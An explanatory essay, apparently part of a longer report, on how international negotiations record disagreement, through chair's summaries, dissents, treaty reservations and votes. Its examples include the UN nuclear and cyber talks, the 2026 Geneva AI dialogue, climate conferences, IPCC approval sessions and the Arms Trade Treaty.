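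States that wanted their names attached to their objections could give explanations of position. The document archive of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists a separate compendium of these alongside the report and the summary.

### What happened to the disputed parts

The next two reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed outcome, though the immediate causes were different from the questions left to Cabactulan in 2010. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The parties had called for such a conference in the part of the 2010 document that they adopted by consensus, but it had not taken place. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its forces had seized that year.

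States that wanted timelines pursued them through a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted for in 2017. It requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to destroy its weapons under a legally binding, time-bound plan. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The majority recorded in 2010 was real, but it did not include the states that would have had to agree to the timelines.

The cyber talks provide a better test, because a successor group took up the same subjects and met from 2021 to 2025. In the group's progress report (UN, 2022), states "recalled" the first group's contributions through its agreed report but only "noted" the chair's summary and the list of proposals attached to it. The final report, from July 2025, made the same distinction. "Noted" is a neutral term in UN usage, so four more years of talks had not raised the summary's standing.

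The successor group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, kept all states in the talks. It agreed on three annual reports and a final report by consensus, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), and set up a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity. It achieved less on law. States had already reaffirmed many times that international law applies and had begun to discuss how, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026). An early draft of the 2025 report partly addressed this by stating that a cyber operation may count as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that does. The EU, Britain, South Korea and others supported this sentence, but it was removed at the request of Russia, Cuba, Iran and others, as Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way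 for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes.

The 2025 report also left out humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in war. Two months after the split of March 2021, a smaller UN group of 25 government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, had agreed that this law applies in armed conflict. More than twenty states wanted the 2025 report to refer to it, but ten, including Russia, China and Iran, called the question contentious.

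Some of the wording that disappeared in 2025 had been agreed before. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) criticised the chair for removing earlier consensus language that reaffirmed the applicability of international law. That criticism may be too broad, because Digital Watch found that the final report still affirmed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies. Both accounts report that references to humanitarian law were lost. China, on the other side of the debate, wanted to keep a call to use information technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes", which it said had long been part of the group's consensus, but the final report dropped the word "exclusively".

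So a passage agreed in one report could still be left out of the next. Every new consensus text needs everyone's consent again, and any state can reject wording it accepted before. A sentence moved into a chair's summary has low standing, but nobody can later remove it. The disputed legal passages of 2021 are still in the chair's summary, and anyone can propose them again.

Global Partners Digital thought negotiators at the 2025 talks had treated consensus as an end in itself. It also blamed governments that supported the legal wording for not insisting on it. This criticism seems fair, though insisting might have put at risk the new permanent forum, which many of those governments also wanted.

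### What the Geneva summary calls convergence

The UN chose from the start to record its AI talks in a summary. General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the Global Dialogue, does not provide for a negotiated declaration at the first meeting. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

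- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

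Few governments would object to any of the four points in public. The points leave most of the difficult questions open, such as which risks should stop a company from releasing a system and who would decide. The UN's FAQ adds that they are the co-chairs' own observations and "not a negotiated outcome document", so it would be wrong to cite them as the agreed view of 163 countries.

In the summary, the co-chairs acknowledge that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That phrase covers almost everything an agreement would have to settle, but it doesn't name the governments on each side or give their reasons.

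Other records of the summer give some idea of the reasons for it. On priorities, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in the UN's consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, the American representative stressed adoption and economic growth, while the EU's warned against a race to the bottom. On institutional forms, governments can agree that nobody can govern AI alone and still want to work with different partners. That same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States had already gathered 34 other countries behind a pro-growth joint statement on AI.

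The point about human rights is harder to judge. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared delegations' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their statement, and Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights in theirs. The article concludes that a global approach based on human rights divides governments.

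If so, the co-chairs reported convergence on a subject that divides governments. But leaving a subject out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition to it. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so it appears on both sides of the comparison, and Japan is an unlikely opponent of human rights law. The statements show that governments give human rights different weight, but only a negotiation could establish how many would refuse a text that mentioned them.

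### Where the risks went

One of the four thematic sessions in Geneva was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but none of the four points of convergence is mainly about safety. The first mentions risks in general and the third mentions harm to children, but none mentions testing powerful systems, keeping them under human control or preventing their use to make weapons. The UN's scientific panel had told the same meeting that reliable methods of control lag behind what AI agents can do.

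CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reports that some participants asked the co-chairs to write "red lines" into their summary, including bans on social scoring, manipulative design and AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse. The list also included AI that uses lethal force, although the resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military matters. At a separate meeting straight after the Dialogue, participants discussed red lines and a principle of controllability as commitments to advance before the New York meeting, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

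The co-chairs could have called red lines an area of convergence, since nobody had to approve their text. But they would have gained little if important governments had then denied that it existed. Chairs therefore have less freedom in practice than they appear to, and probably the least on subjects where powerful states disagree.

### What New York has to do with it

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs. They have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, because they also need governments to agree on the "common understandings" that the resolution calls for.

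The resolution requires them to take the Geneva summary into account. It does not require them to start from the summary's four points, and it does not specify what happens if governments fail to agree. Any common understandings will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation expects to take place in September 2027. During that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. The Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, as participants pointed out in a meeting described by Tanner and colleagues.

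The summary has some practical influence even though it has no formal standing. The new co-chairs have only a few months to consult nearly two hundred governments, so they will probably start from the four points on which their predecessors reported convergence. If a subject is missing from those points, as human control of advanced systems is, a government has to raise it again.

### The Bletchley summit of 2023

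The British government had an easier task when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited a much smaller group and chose a narrower subject, the risks of the most advanced AI models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a short declaration in which they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The UK government also published its own summary as chair. The summary could cite the declaration for an agreed view of the risks and then add what people had said in the discussions. It reported that "participants" exchanged views on the most significant risks and opportunities and "recognised" certain points. Companies and researchers attended as well as governments, so the word "participants" does not show whether a minister, a company director or a professor held a particular view.

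The chair was also less detached than the co-chairs in Geneva. Britain had organised the summit to promote work on AI safety, and a week earlier had published its own paper on the risks as a starting point for the discussion. The UN resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, which makes it harder for a single government's priorities to shape the summary. This requirement may also lead the co-chairs to favour points that nobody will dispute.

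The earlier summit produced the clearer statement about severe risks because governments there adopted a declaration. The British summary alone would have shown only that the British government thought participants were worried.

### Do summaries hide conflict?

Critics of chair's summaries can point to the Geneva text. Its four points describe only convergence, so a minister who relies on them won't learn that governments disagree about human rights language, institutions and the importance of safety. Few ministers will read the separate statements, though many are on the UN's website. A chair who wants the meeting to look successful has good reason to describe convergence at length and disagreement in one sentence.

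The UN defends the format in its FAQ on the ground that every country can take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of a formal negotiation. This argument has some merit, because a government that does not have to accept the result has one less reason to stay away, or to spend the meeting preventing a result. The United States sent a representative to Geneva in July 2026, but two months later it blocked consensus on a negotiated declaration on pandemics. The subjects were different, and nobody can know whether the Americans would have stayed away from a negotiation on AI.

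The cyber talks only partly support the defence. Russia, China, the United States and the EU all stayed in the process for years after the split of 2021, and they agreed to make it permanent. This gave them more time to settle their legal disputes, but they made little progress, and by 2025 governments were arguing even over where to discuss them. The chair had proposed a special group on international law. The United States opposed it because some states planned to use it to pursue new binding obligations, and the chair's later draft left it out.

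A summary can also be specific. The chair of the five invented states reported, without naming anyone, that one delegation found the evidence insufficient and that others cared more about immediate harms. The Geneva co-chairs could have done the same with "scope, priorities and institutional forms" by setting out the main positions on each and the reasons for them. No government would have had to accept that account, so there would have been little risk of driving any away. It would also have been more useful to Williams and Cha, who have to find out before May whether governments that did not object to "convergence" in someone else's text will agree to it in their own.

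## Dissents attached to an agreed text: statements, footnotes and annexes

A government can let others adopt a text and still attach its disagreement to it. Diplomats often call any such disagreement a "reservation", but the word has a narrow legal meaning, and most attached dissents do not change a state's obligations.

### What a dissent does to a state's obligations

A state that has joined a consensus can give an *explanation of position*, usually straight after the text is adopted. The statement goes into the meeting record and leaves the text unchanged. At the UN climate conference in Doha in 2012, the United States let a package of decisions pass and then gave its interpretation of them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 November* (2012). One decision referred to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries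 should do more. The United States said it accepted the reference only so far as it was consistent with earlier agreements. It could cite this statement if another government later invoked the principle against it, but the statement did not exempt it from anything.

A *footnoted or annexed dissent* appears in the document itself, so readers need not search the meeting records for it. Governments attach such dissents mainly to scientific assessments, though members of the UN's food standards body have a related practice. An assessment creates no legal duties for a dissent to remove, so the dissent only prevents others from claiming that the government agreed.

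Sometimes the chair declares a text adopted even though a state refuses to join the consensus. This is an *overridden objection*, and the meeting's report normally mentions it. The decision applies to the objector as it does to everyone else, though it may not be legally binding. When governments discussed the status of climate conference decisions at Cancún in 2010, most did not consider them binding, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). If the chair overrides an objection to a new treaty or an amendment, the objector can usually avoid the new duties by not ratifying it.

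Only a *treaty reservation* changes a state's legal obligations. The rules are in Articles 2 and 19 to 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980). A reservation is a "unilateral statement, however phrased or named", which a state makes when it signs or joins a treaty to exclude or modify a provision's legal effect on itself. Earlier definitions were largely similar, according to the legal commentary *Article 19 Formulation of reservations*. The words "however phrased or named" mean that a government cannot avoid the rules by calling its reservation an interpretation. It also cannot make a reservation that the treaty forbids or that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

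Suppose the five invented states join a large treaty that lets the parties inspect each other's AI laboratories, and Estova makes a reservation excluding the article on inspections. The reservation's effect depends on how each of the others responds.

| Response to Estova's reservation | Does the treaty apply between the two states? | Can they inspect each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Averra accepts it, or raises no objection within twelve months | Yes | No |
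| Corvia objects, but still wants the treaty to apply | Yes | No |
| Dunmark objects, and declares that the treaty will not apply between it and Estova | No | No |

Averra, Corvia and Dunmark can still inspect each other, because a reservation affects only the relations of the state that made it. Corvia's objection has little practical effect, since Corvia and Estova cannot inspect each other either way. But if a treaty is among only a few states, and each joined only because the others accepted all of it, every party has to accept a reservation. This stricter rule could matter for an agreement among the handful of countries that develop the most advanced AI.

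Many treaties limit or forbid reservations. The UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement all forbid them, so a government that dislikes part of a climate treaty has to use one of the weaker devices or stay out. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one reservation, for federal states.

### Cancún: one objection on the record

In the climate talks, one objection should be enough to stop a decision, since the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. At Copenhagen in 2009, a few governments opposed an accord that a small group of leaders had drafted, and after thirteen hours of debate the conference merely took note of it. A year later at Cancún, the conference adopted the main decisions even though Bolivia alone opposed them.

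Bolivia complained that one of the decisions put off new emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol indefinitely and opened the way to a system of voluntary pledges. It also pointed out that the decision referred to a document that did not yet exist. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, promised to record Bolivia's concerns in the conference report and brought down the gavel.

Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, then argued that there is no consensus if anyone explicitly objects. Espinosa replied that consensus did not give one delegation a veto, and that she "cannot disregard the position and requests of 193 parties".

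Solón's definition is the usual one and matches the one in the law of the sea convention. The American delegation defended the adoption on different grounds. It observed that the parties had never adopted their rules of procedure, and that their practice had been closer to general agreement than to consensus. "General agreement" fairly describes what Espinosa relied on, but it leaves open how many objections a president may disregard. One objection evidently did not prevent adoption, but no rule establishes whether five would.

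Espinosa succeeded largely because nobody joined Bolivia. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin described standing ovations and loud cheers, and delegates from many of the most vulnerable countries spoke in favour of the texts. But according to Third World Network, many developing countries had concerns and went along because they faced an all-or-nothing choice. Third World Resurgence adds that some delegations asked the conference to let Bolivia voice its concerns, while others urged it to adopt the texts unchanged.

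Bolivia was isolated, but it was right on some points. The missing document came out only after the conference, and the Paris Agreement rests on pledges that governments choose for themselves. Still, the other governments got decisions that set up the Green Climate Fund and brought countries' emissions pledges into the UN process, and Bolivia stayed in the talks.

### Doha and the lost session in Bonn

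Two years later, in Doha, the parties were due to adopt an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol that set a second round of targets. It limited how many surplus emissions allowances countries could carry over from the first round, and Russia had a surplus.

*Developing countries unhappy over low ambition in Doha outcomes* (Abdul Aziz and Raman, 2012) describes how, on the afternoon of the last day, the president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah of Qatar, asked for comments at an informal meeting. When nobody spoke, he took the silence as agreement. At the formal meeting that evening, he gavelled the decisions through in quick succession. After the applause, the Russian delegate protested that he had raised his nameplate beforehand and banged it on the table. Al-Attiyah replied that the report would include the objection and a proposal from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus.

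People who followed the talks disagreed about whether Russia had a case. Lanchbery, who was in the room for a British bird charity, thought Russia had objected too late, because its negotiator had sat through the long silence in the afternoon. But the afternoon meeting was informal and could not adopt anything, and a delegation may reasonably wait until the chair formally puts the decision to the conference. Korppoo, a researcher on Russian climate policy, thought the three countries had raised an important point, since the conference had adopted the amendment against their wishes and stretched an already vague idea of consensus.

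The override hardly changed Russia's legal duties, because Russia had not taken a target for the second round and could decline to accept the amendment. It may have lost more commercially, because the EU, Japan, Switzerland and others declared immediately afterwards that they would not buy surplus allowances. Bolivia, which had protested when the chair gavelled through the Cancún agreements, praised the limit on surplus allowances as one of Doha's achievements.

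Russia, Ukraine and Belarus raised the matter again in June 2013, when the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, one of the climate convention's two standing bodies, met in Bonn. They asked for a new agenda item on how the parties take decisions. Other governments agreed that the subject was important but wanted to discuss it under an existing item. The three refused, and the body could not adopt its agenda without them.

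By 11 June the body had lost eight days, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 2013* (2013). Its chair, Tomasz Chruszczow of Poland, then offered Russia, Ukraine and Belarus a working group that would start at once and a formal assurance, recorded in the meeting's report, that the parties would address the issue. Nearly every group of countries supported the offer, but the three turned it down. Tuvalu's delegate compared their tactic to "deliberately crashing a car to show that the seatbelts don't work". The developing countries asked Chruszczow to gavel the agenda through anyway, which would have repeated the conduct the three were protesting. He declined, and the two-week session ended without any substantive work.

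Both conference presidents had promised to record the objection, but Bolivia kept negotiating while Russia stopped a negotiating body's work. Bolivia had spoken at length before the gavel fell, whereas Russia did not get to speak at all. Lanchbery thought the dispute was mainly about pride for Russia, and if he was right, being heard first might have mattered a lot. But Russia also had allowances to sell and two allies, and two cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

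Recording the objection clearly did not satisfy Russia, which rejected a further written assurance in Bonn and cited the treatment of Bolivia in Cancún as an earlier example of the same problem. A state that loses one decision in a consensus body can still veto the next, including the decision to adopt an agenda. Al-Attiyah could have let Russia speak first, but he would then have had to either stop or overrule it openly, as Espinosa had done with Bolivia. Letting Russia speak would have been riskier that night, but it might have prevented the loss of two weeks in June.

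The damage was limited because the other standing body used the spare time to make progress on forests and agriculture, and the implementation body resumed work in Warsaw that November.

### How governments approve a scientific summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, must make its best efforts to reach consensus under its governing principles (IPCC, 2013). If it cannot reach consensus on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differences over science go into the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go into the report of the session.

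Governments have much more control over the summary for policymakers than over the full report. Under the panel's procedures (IPCC, 2013), they *approve* the summary after discussing it line by line. They only *accept* the full report, meaning they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated its wording.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes line-by-line approval, based partly on her observation of sessions between 2014 and 2022. Delegates comment on a sentence or figure, and the scientists who wrote it respond from a podium. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the scientists in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many remain unhappy, they form a contact group, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and bring a new version back to the full meeting. If a few delegations still disagree, the panel can note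 their disagreement in the summary or in the meeting's report. If many still disagree, governments may delete the passage.

The authors have some power, because changing the text without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, recalled that when the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative". The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

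### One week in Incheon

In October 2018, delegates from more than 130 countries met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve a summary on global warming of 1.5°C. They reviewed it line by line for a week and through the last night, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018).

One of their disputes was about what scientists did not know. Third World Network reported that Saudi Arabia wanted a general statement on the state of knowledge, complaining that the report had little information on what it would cost to limit warming to 1.5°C and lacked regional assessments. Tanzania, Egypt, Pakistan, India and China also wanted the summary to mention such gaps early. The EU called a general statement at the beginning "unusual". Its discomfort is understandable, since readers who met a list of unknowns first might have trusted the findings less. The governments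 compromised by mentioning the gaps in the introduction without listing them. They agreed on a sentence noting only that the summary identifies knowledge gaps associated with the report's chapters.

Saudi Arabia also objected to a passage on the need for sharp cuts in the use of fossil fuels, its main export. One participant told journalists that the country gave way when the panel was about to record its objection in a footnote. De Pryck observes that governments dislike being named in a summary that the whole world will read, and generally ask to have their reservations put in the minutes instead. The prospect of a footnote can therefore lead a government to drop an objection when argument has failed. That is useful if the government was bluffing, but a government with a sound scientific point might also drop it to avoid standing alone.

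The United States put a dissent on record at the end of the session in what was in effect an explanation of position, stating that approval of the summary "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". According to Third World Network, the American delegation argued that governments had not negotiated the underlying report line by line.

The statement partly foreshadowed a dispute at the December 2018 climate conference in Katowice over whether to "welcome" the report. Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States insisted that the conference only "take note" of it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report at COP24*. The conference eventually compromised by welcoming the report's "timely completion", which committed no one to its findings. A government can evidently approve every sentence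 of a scientific summary and still resist its use two months later.

Readers of the finished summary often cannot tell that there was a dispute. In 2014, while preparing for the Paris negotiations, governments quarrelled over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and took it out of the summary. Frustrated authors suggested that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. Press reports sometimes reveal these disputes. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that India, Bolivia and China had requested a sentence suggesting that technology transfers would affect how quickly the world cuts emissions, and that the United States had opposed it.

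### The agriculture assessment of 2008

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) is an example of governments writing out and publishing their dissents. About 400 experts reviewed how agricultural research could reduce hunger and poverty, and governments considered the results in Johannesburg in April 2008. Fifty-eight governments approved the executive summary of the main report, according to the IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary*. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it and entered reservations in an annex.

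A dissent can reveal little about the disagreement behind it. In the IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, Australia wrote that it "cannot agree with all assertions and options in the report", but did not specify which ones it rejected. In the IAASTD's *Reservations on NAE Report*, on the volume about North America and Europe, Canada was only slightly more precise. It expressed concern about balance and policy suggestions, but asked that governments consider the reports.

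The notes that some governments added on particular passages are more useful. China and the United States did not think the section on biotechnology was balanced and comprehensive. Britain pointed out that "food sovereignty" had no international definition. China and Britain still approved the whole summary, so a government could object to one section without withholding support from the rest.

Each volume also needed its own annex. Australia's statement is repeated word for word in the IAASTD's *Reservations on Global Report* (2009). Otherwise, someone who read only the longer report would not have known that Australia disagreed.

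There is little sign that governments changed their policies because of the assessment, and they never commissioned a second one. When they reformed the UN's Committee on World Food Security in 2009, they gave it a standing panel of experts whose reports do not need governments' approval. The three reservations may have made the assessment easier to ignore, but they cannot explain why the governments that approved it also did little with it. Annexing the dissents at least allowed governments to publish the summary, whereas in 2025 they could not agree on a summary for a major UN environment report.

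### Ice sheets and disagreement among scientists

Governments can only attach a dissent to what the scientists give them, and some disagreements may be left out before that stage. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus could exclude or play down extreme possibilities. They thought that governments by then needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than another consensus.

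Oppenheimer and colleagues' main example was the panel's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. According to the article, which Grist carried, this range came largely from the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and a gradual response from the ice sheets. It did not include the possibility that the ice sheets would start to flow into the sea much faster, which scientists could not yet model reliably. Oppenheimer and colleagues worried that policymakers would focus on the numbers. A town council planning a sea wall, for instance, could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

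*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in reply, called several statements by the panel's critics misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. The summary did warn that its range left out rapid changes in ice flow, which scientists could not model, and that the sea could rise further. But the warning was only a sentence, and people who quote a projection tend to quote the number.

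The panel had been more confident in 2001, when its previous report expressed a consensus about how the West Antarctic ice sheet would affect sea level. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later used interviews and IPCC documents to study why that consensus had broken down by 2007. They attributed the breakdown partly to new evidence and partly to how the panel had chosen its authors and how those authors worked together (abstract reproduced in Curry 2012, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*). If they are right, a different group of experts might have given governments a projection, or at least a range of opinions, from much the same evidence.

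Scientists may also be cautious without any pressure from a consensus rule. In 1978, John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea levels by several metres. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist at NASA, recalled that people treated scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, although it was not obvious who was right. He also believed that scientists who played down the danger found it easier to get research funding. If so, ending government approval would not by itself make scientific reports bolder.

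After an outside review in 2010, the IPCC issued new guidance to authors on handling uncertainty and revised its procedures, including those for reviews and approval sessions (IPCC, 2011). Authors now express their confidence in a finding on a common scale, which depends mainly on how good the evidence is and how far published studies agree. They must also identify competing views with significant scientific support and give the arguments for them.

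The panel's 2021 report, for example, put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 63 to 101 centimetres if emissions are very high. It added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. The town council would now find a figure for the outcome that most scientists think unlikely, which is harder to overlook than a warning without one. The common scale is cruder, because "low agreement" may mean either that experts are evenly split or that they hold several different views.

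In 2010, the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore partly defended consensus. They argued that a scientific body can take a joint position without pretending to be unanimous. Its members can agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's position even though some still think it wrong, as long as the group reports the disagreement. Beatty and Moore saw a persistent minority as a good sign, since it suggests that the majority had to defend its conclusion against serious opposition.

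The IPCC meets only part of this condition. De Pryck quotes Moore's later description of consensus as a "suspension of disagreement", which fits a meeting where the chair treats silence as assent. But she finds that an approved summary hides the disagreements behind it. The scale IPCC authors use makes some scientific disagreement visible, while governments' objections mostly appear only in the minutes, if anyone records them at all.

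Beatty and Moore's argument also works better for scientists than for governments. A glaciologist who dissents from a projection of sea level presumably thinks it is wrong. A government that objects to a sentence about fossil fuels may have other reasons, and readers need to know them before they treat the objection as evidence about the climate. The IPCC's rule is meant to help by putting scientific and policy differences in separate documents. But it does not specify who decides whether a difference is about science or policy, and a government with a policy objection has a strong incentive to call it scientific.

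## Going ahead without consensus: votes, opt-in declarations and unapproved reports

A government that attaches a dissent still allows the others to adopt the text. If a government refuses to allow this, the others have to give up or go ahead without it. They can adopt the text by vote if the rules allow it. Those who agree can also sign a declaration among themselves, and scientists can publish a report that governments have declined to approve. These routes all produce a finished document, but often without the support of the governments whose conduct the others most want to change.

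### The working group on nuclear disarmament

In December 2015 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a working group on the laws that a world without nuclear weapons would need. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the group, according to *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states had opposed the group, partly because they thought any such body should decide by consensus.

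The states that did come to Geneva, for fifteen days between February and August 2016, disagreed about what to do first. Most wanted to ban nuclear weapons soon and work out later how to dismantle the arsenals and check that they were gone. A smaller group, largely allies of the United States, preferred what they called a "progressive approach". They would first bring the test ban treaty into force, stop producing material for bombs and reduce the arsenals, and would consider a general ban only when few weapons were left. Austria, which wanted a ban, thought these states were mainly trying to protect the nuclear deterrence they relied on.

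The group set out both positions in its report, the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), and indicated how many states supported each. "A majority of States" wanted negotiations on a ban to begin in 2017. According to a footnote, this majority included the members of the African Group (54 states), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (10) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (33). "A number of States", at least 24 according to another footnote, supported the progressive approach. The group listed the measures proposed under the progressive approach in one annex and possible elements of a new treaty in another, and noted under each that it had not agreed on the contents.

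Most chair's summaries are much vaguer than this. Still, the footnotes gave the number of members in regional groups, not the number of delegates in the room. The three groups had 97 members together, but only 62 states voted for the recommendation for a ban.

That vote was unplanned. Delegates had negotiated the recommendation until late on the night before the last day. In *OEWG recommends the General Assembly ban nuclear weapons in 2017*, a report for a group that campaigned for the ban, Acheson (2016) describes how a minority got "majority support" changed to "widespread support". The draft also only "recognized" that there was a recommendation with widespread support, instead of making the recommendation in the working group's own name. According to Acheson, every other delegation thought the text was agreed when Australia demanded a vote on it.

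Australia was speaking for fourteen states, which thought the draft still implied that the group as a whole supported a ban. But once there was going to be a vote, the majority no longer needed the softer wording it had accepted to avoid one. Guatemala proposed an amendment in which the group itself recommended a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban. The amendment passed by 62 votes to 27, with 8 abstentions, and the group then adopted the whole report by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions. The sentence after the recommendation still recorded that other states did not agree and what they wanted instead.

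Australia may have preferred an open defeat to joining a consensus on a text it disliked. If it wanted a weaker recommendation, it made a mistake, because a minority can win concessions from a majority that wants consensus but has to let the text pass to keep them.

The US State Department rejected the result (Tabirian, 2016, *State Dept.: U.N. Working Group's Push for Nuke Ban 'Unbalanced, Unrealistic'*), but it could not stop the next step either. In December 2016, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the Assembly called for negotiations on a ban under its own rules, which allow voting. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. North Korea voted in a UN committee to start the negotiations but took no part in them, so even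 a vote in favour may commit a government to very little.

### Was the ban treaty worth having?

Critics of the ban predicted that it would achieve nothing without the nuclear powers, and it has not bound any of them. Supporters had expected this. The working group's report called such a treaty "an interim or partial step" and listed as one advantage that it would not need universal support to enter into force. Supporters hoped that the ban would stigmatise nuclear weapons and so put pressure on the states that have them. The policies of those states show little sign of this so far.

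The nuclear powers also complained that a ban would polarise governments. UNIDIR thought this confused cause and effect, since governments were already divided because disarmament had been so slow. The voting gives UNIDIR some support, because the treaty apparently neither reduced nor increased the opposition. In October 2016, 38 states voted in committee against starting negotiations. A year later, with the treaty finished, 38 voted against a resolution on the same subject and 118 voted for it, according to a UN press report on the website of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

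### The Arms Trade Treaty

A treaty adopted by vote can still include the states that matter most. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Governments negotiated it at a UN conference that could adopt it only by consensus. That condition came from the United States, according to DW's *UN Arms Trade Treaty stalls*.

In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the UN Arms Trade Treaty. They called the draft flawed and complained that it did not ban sales to rebel groups, according to TradeArabia's *Iran, N.Korea, Syria block UN arms trade treaty* (2013). They may have had another reason to object, because the treaty prohibits exports that violate an arms embargo and all three were under UN arms sanctions of some kind, as DW pointed out.

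Mexico proposed that the conference adopt the treaty anyway, arguing that nobody had defined "consensus". Mexico had used similar reasoning to override Bolivia's objection at the Cancún climate conference. Several countries liked the idea, but Russia called it "a manipulation of consensus", Fox News reported. The chair, Peter Woolcott of Australia, declared that there was no consensus.

He could follow the rule without ending the treaty's chances because its supporters could take it to the General Assembly. The resolution that set up the conference had allowed for the possibility that the Assembly would act if consensus failed, according to Amnesty International's *Iran, North Korea and Syria cynically block lifesaving arms treaty*. Britain, on behalf of Mexico, Australia and others, asked for a quick vote. On 2 April the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions,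 ReliefWeb reported. China and Russia abstained, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Arms Trade Treaty*.

The parties to the UN climate convention have no other body to turn to. When they failed to reach consensus in Antalya in November 2026, their conference ended without a pact, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Pact* (2026).

The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014. Its parties include the large arms exporters France, Germany and Britain, and China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. Russia has not signed. This record is mixed, but much better than the ban treaty's record with nuclear powers. Open opposition also faded. In December 2016 the Assembly passed a resolution on the treaty by 157 votes to none, with 28 abstentions, according to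 the United Nations.

The timing of the votes is probably part of the explanation. Supporters of the nuclear ban outvoted their opponents before negotiations had started, so the nuclear powers stayed away and did not influence the text. The exporters of conventional weapons negotiated their treaty under a consensus rule. DW reported that several countries with concerns won amendments and then accepted the final draft. By the time the Assembly voted, only three states openly opposed the treaty, and none of them was a leading exporter. The consensus rule had given the exporters a reason to take part, and the vote kept the three opponents from blocking the treaty.

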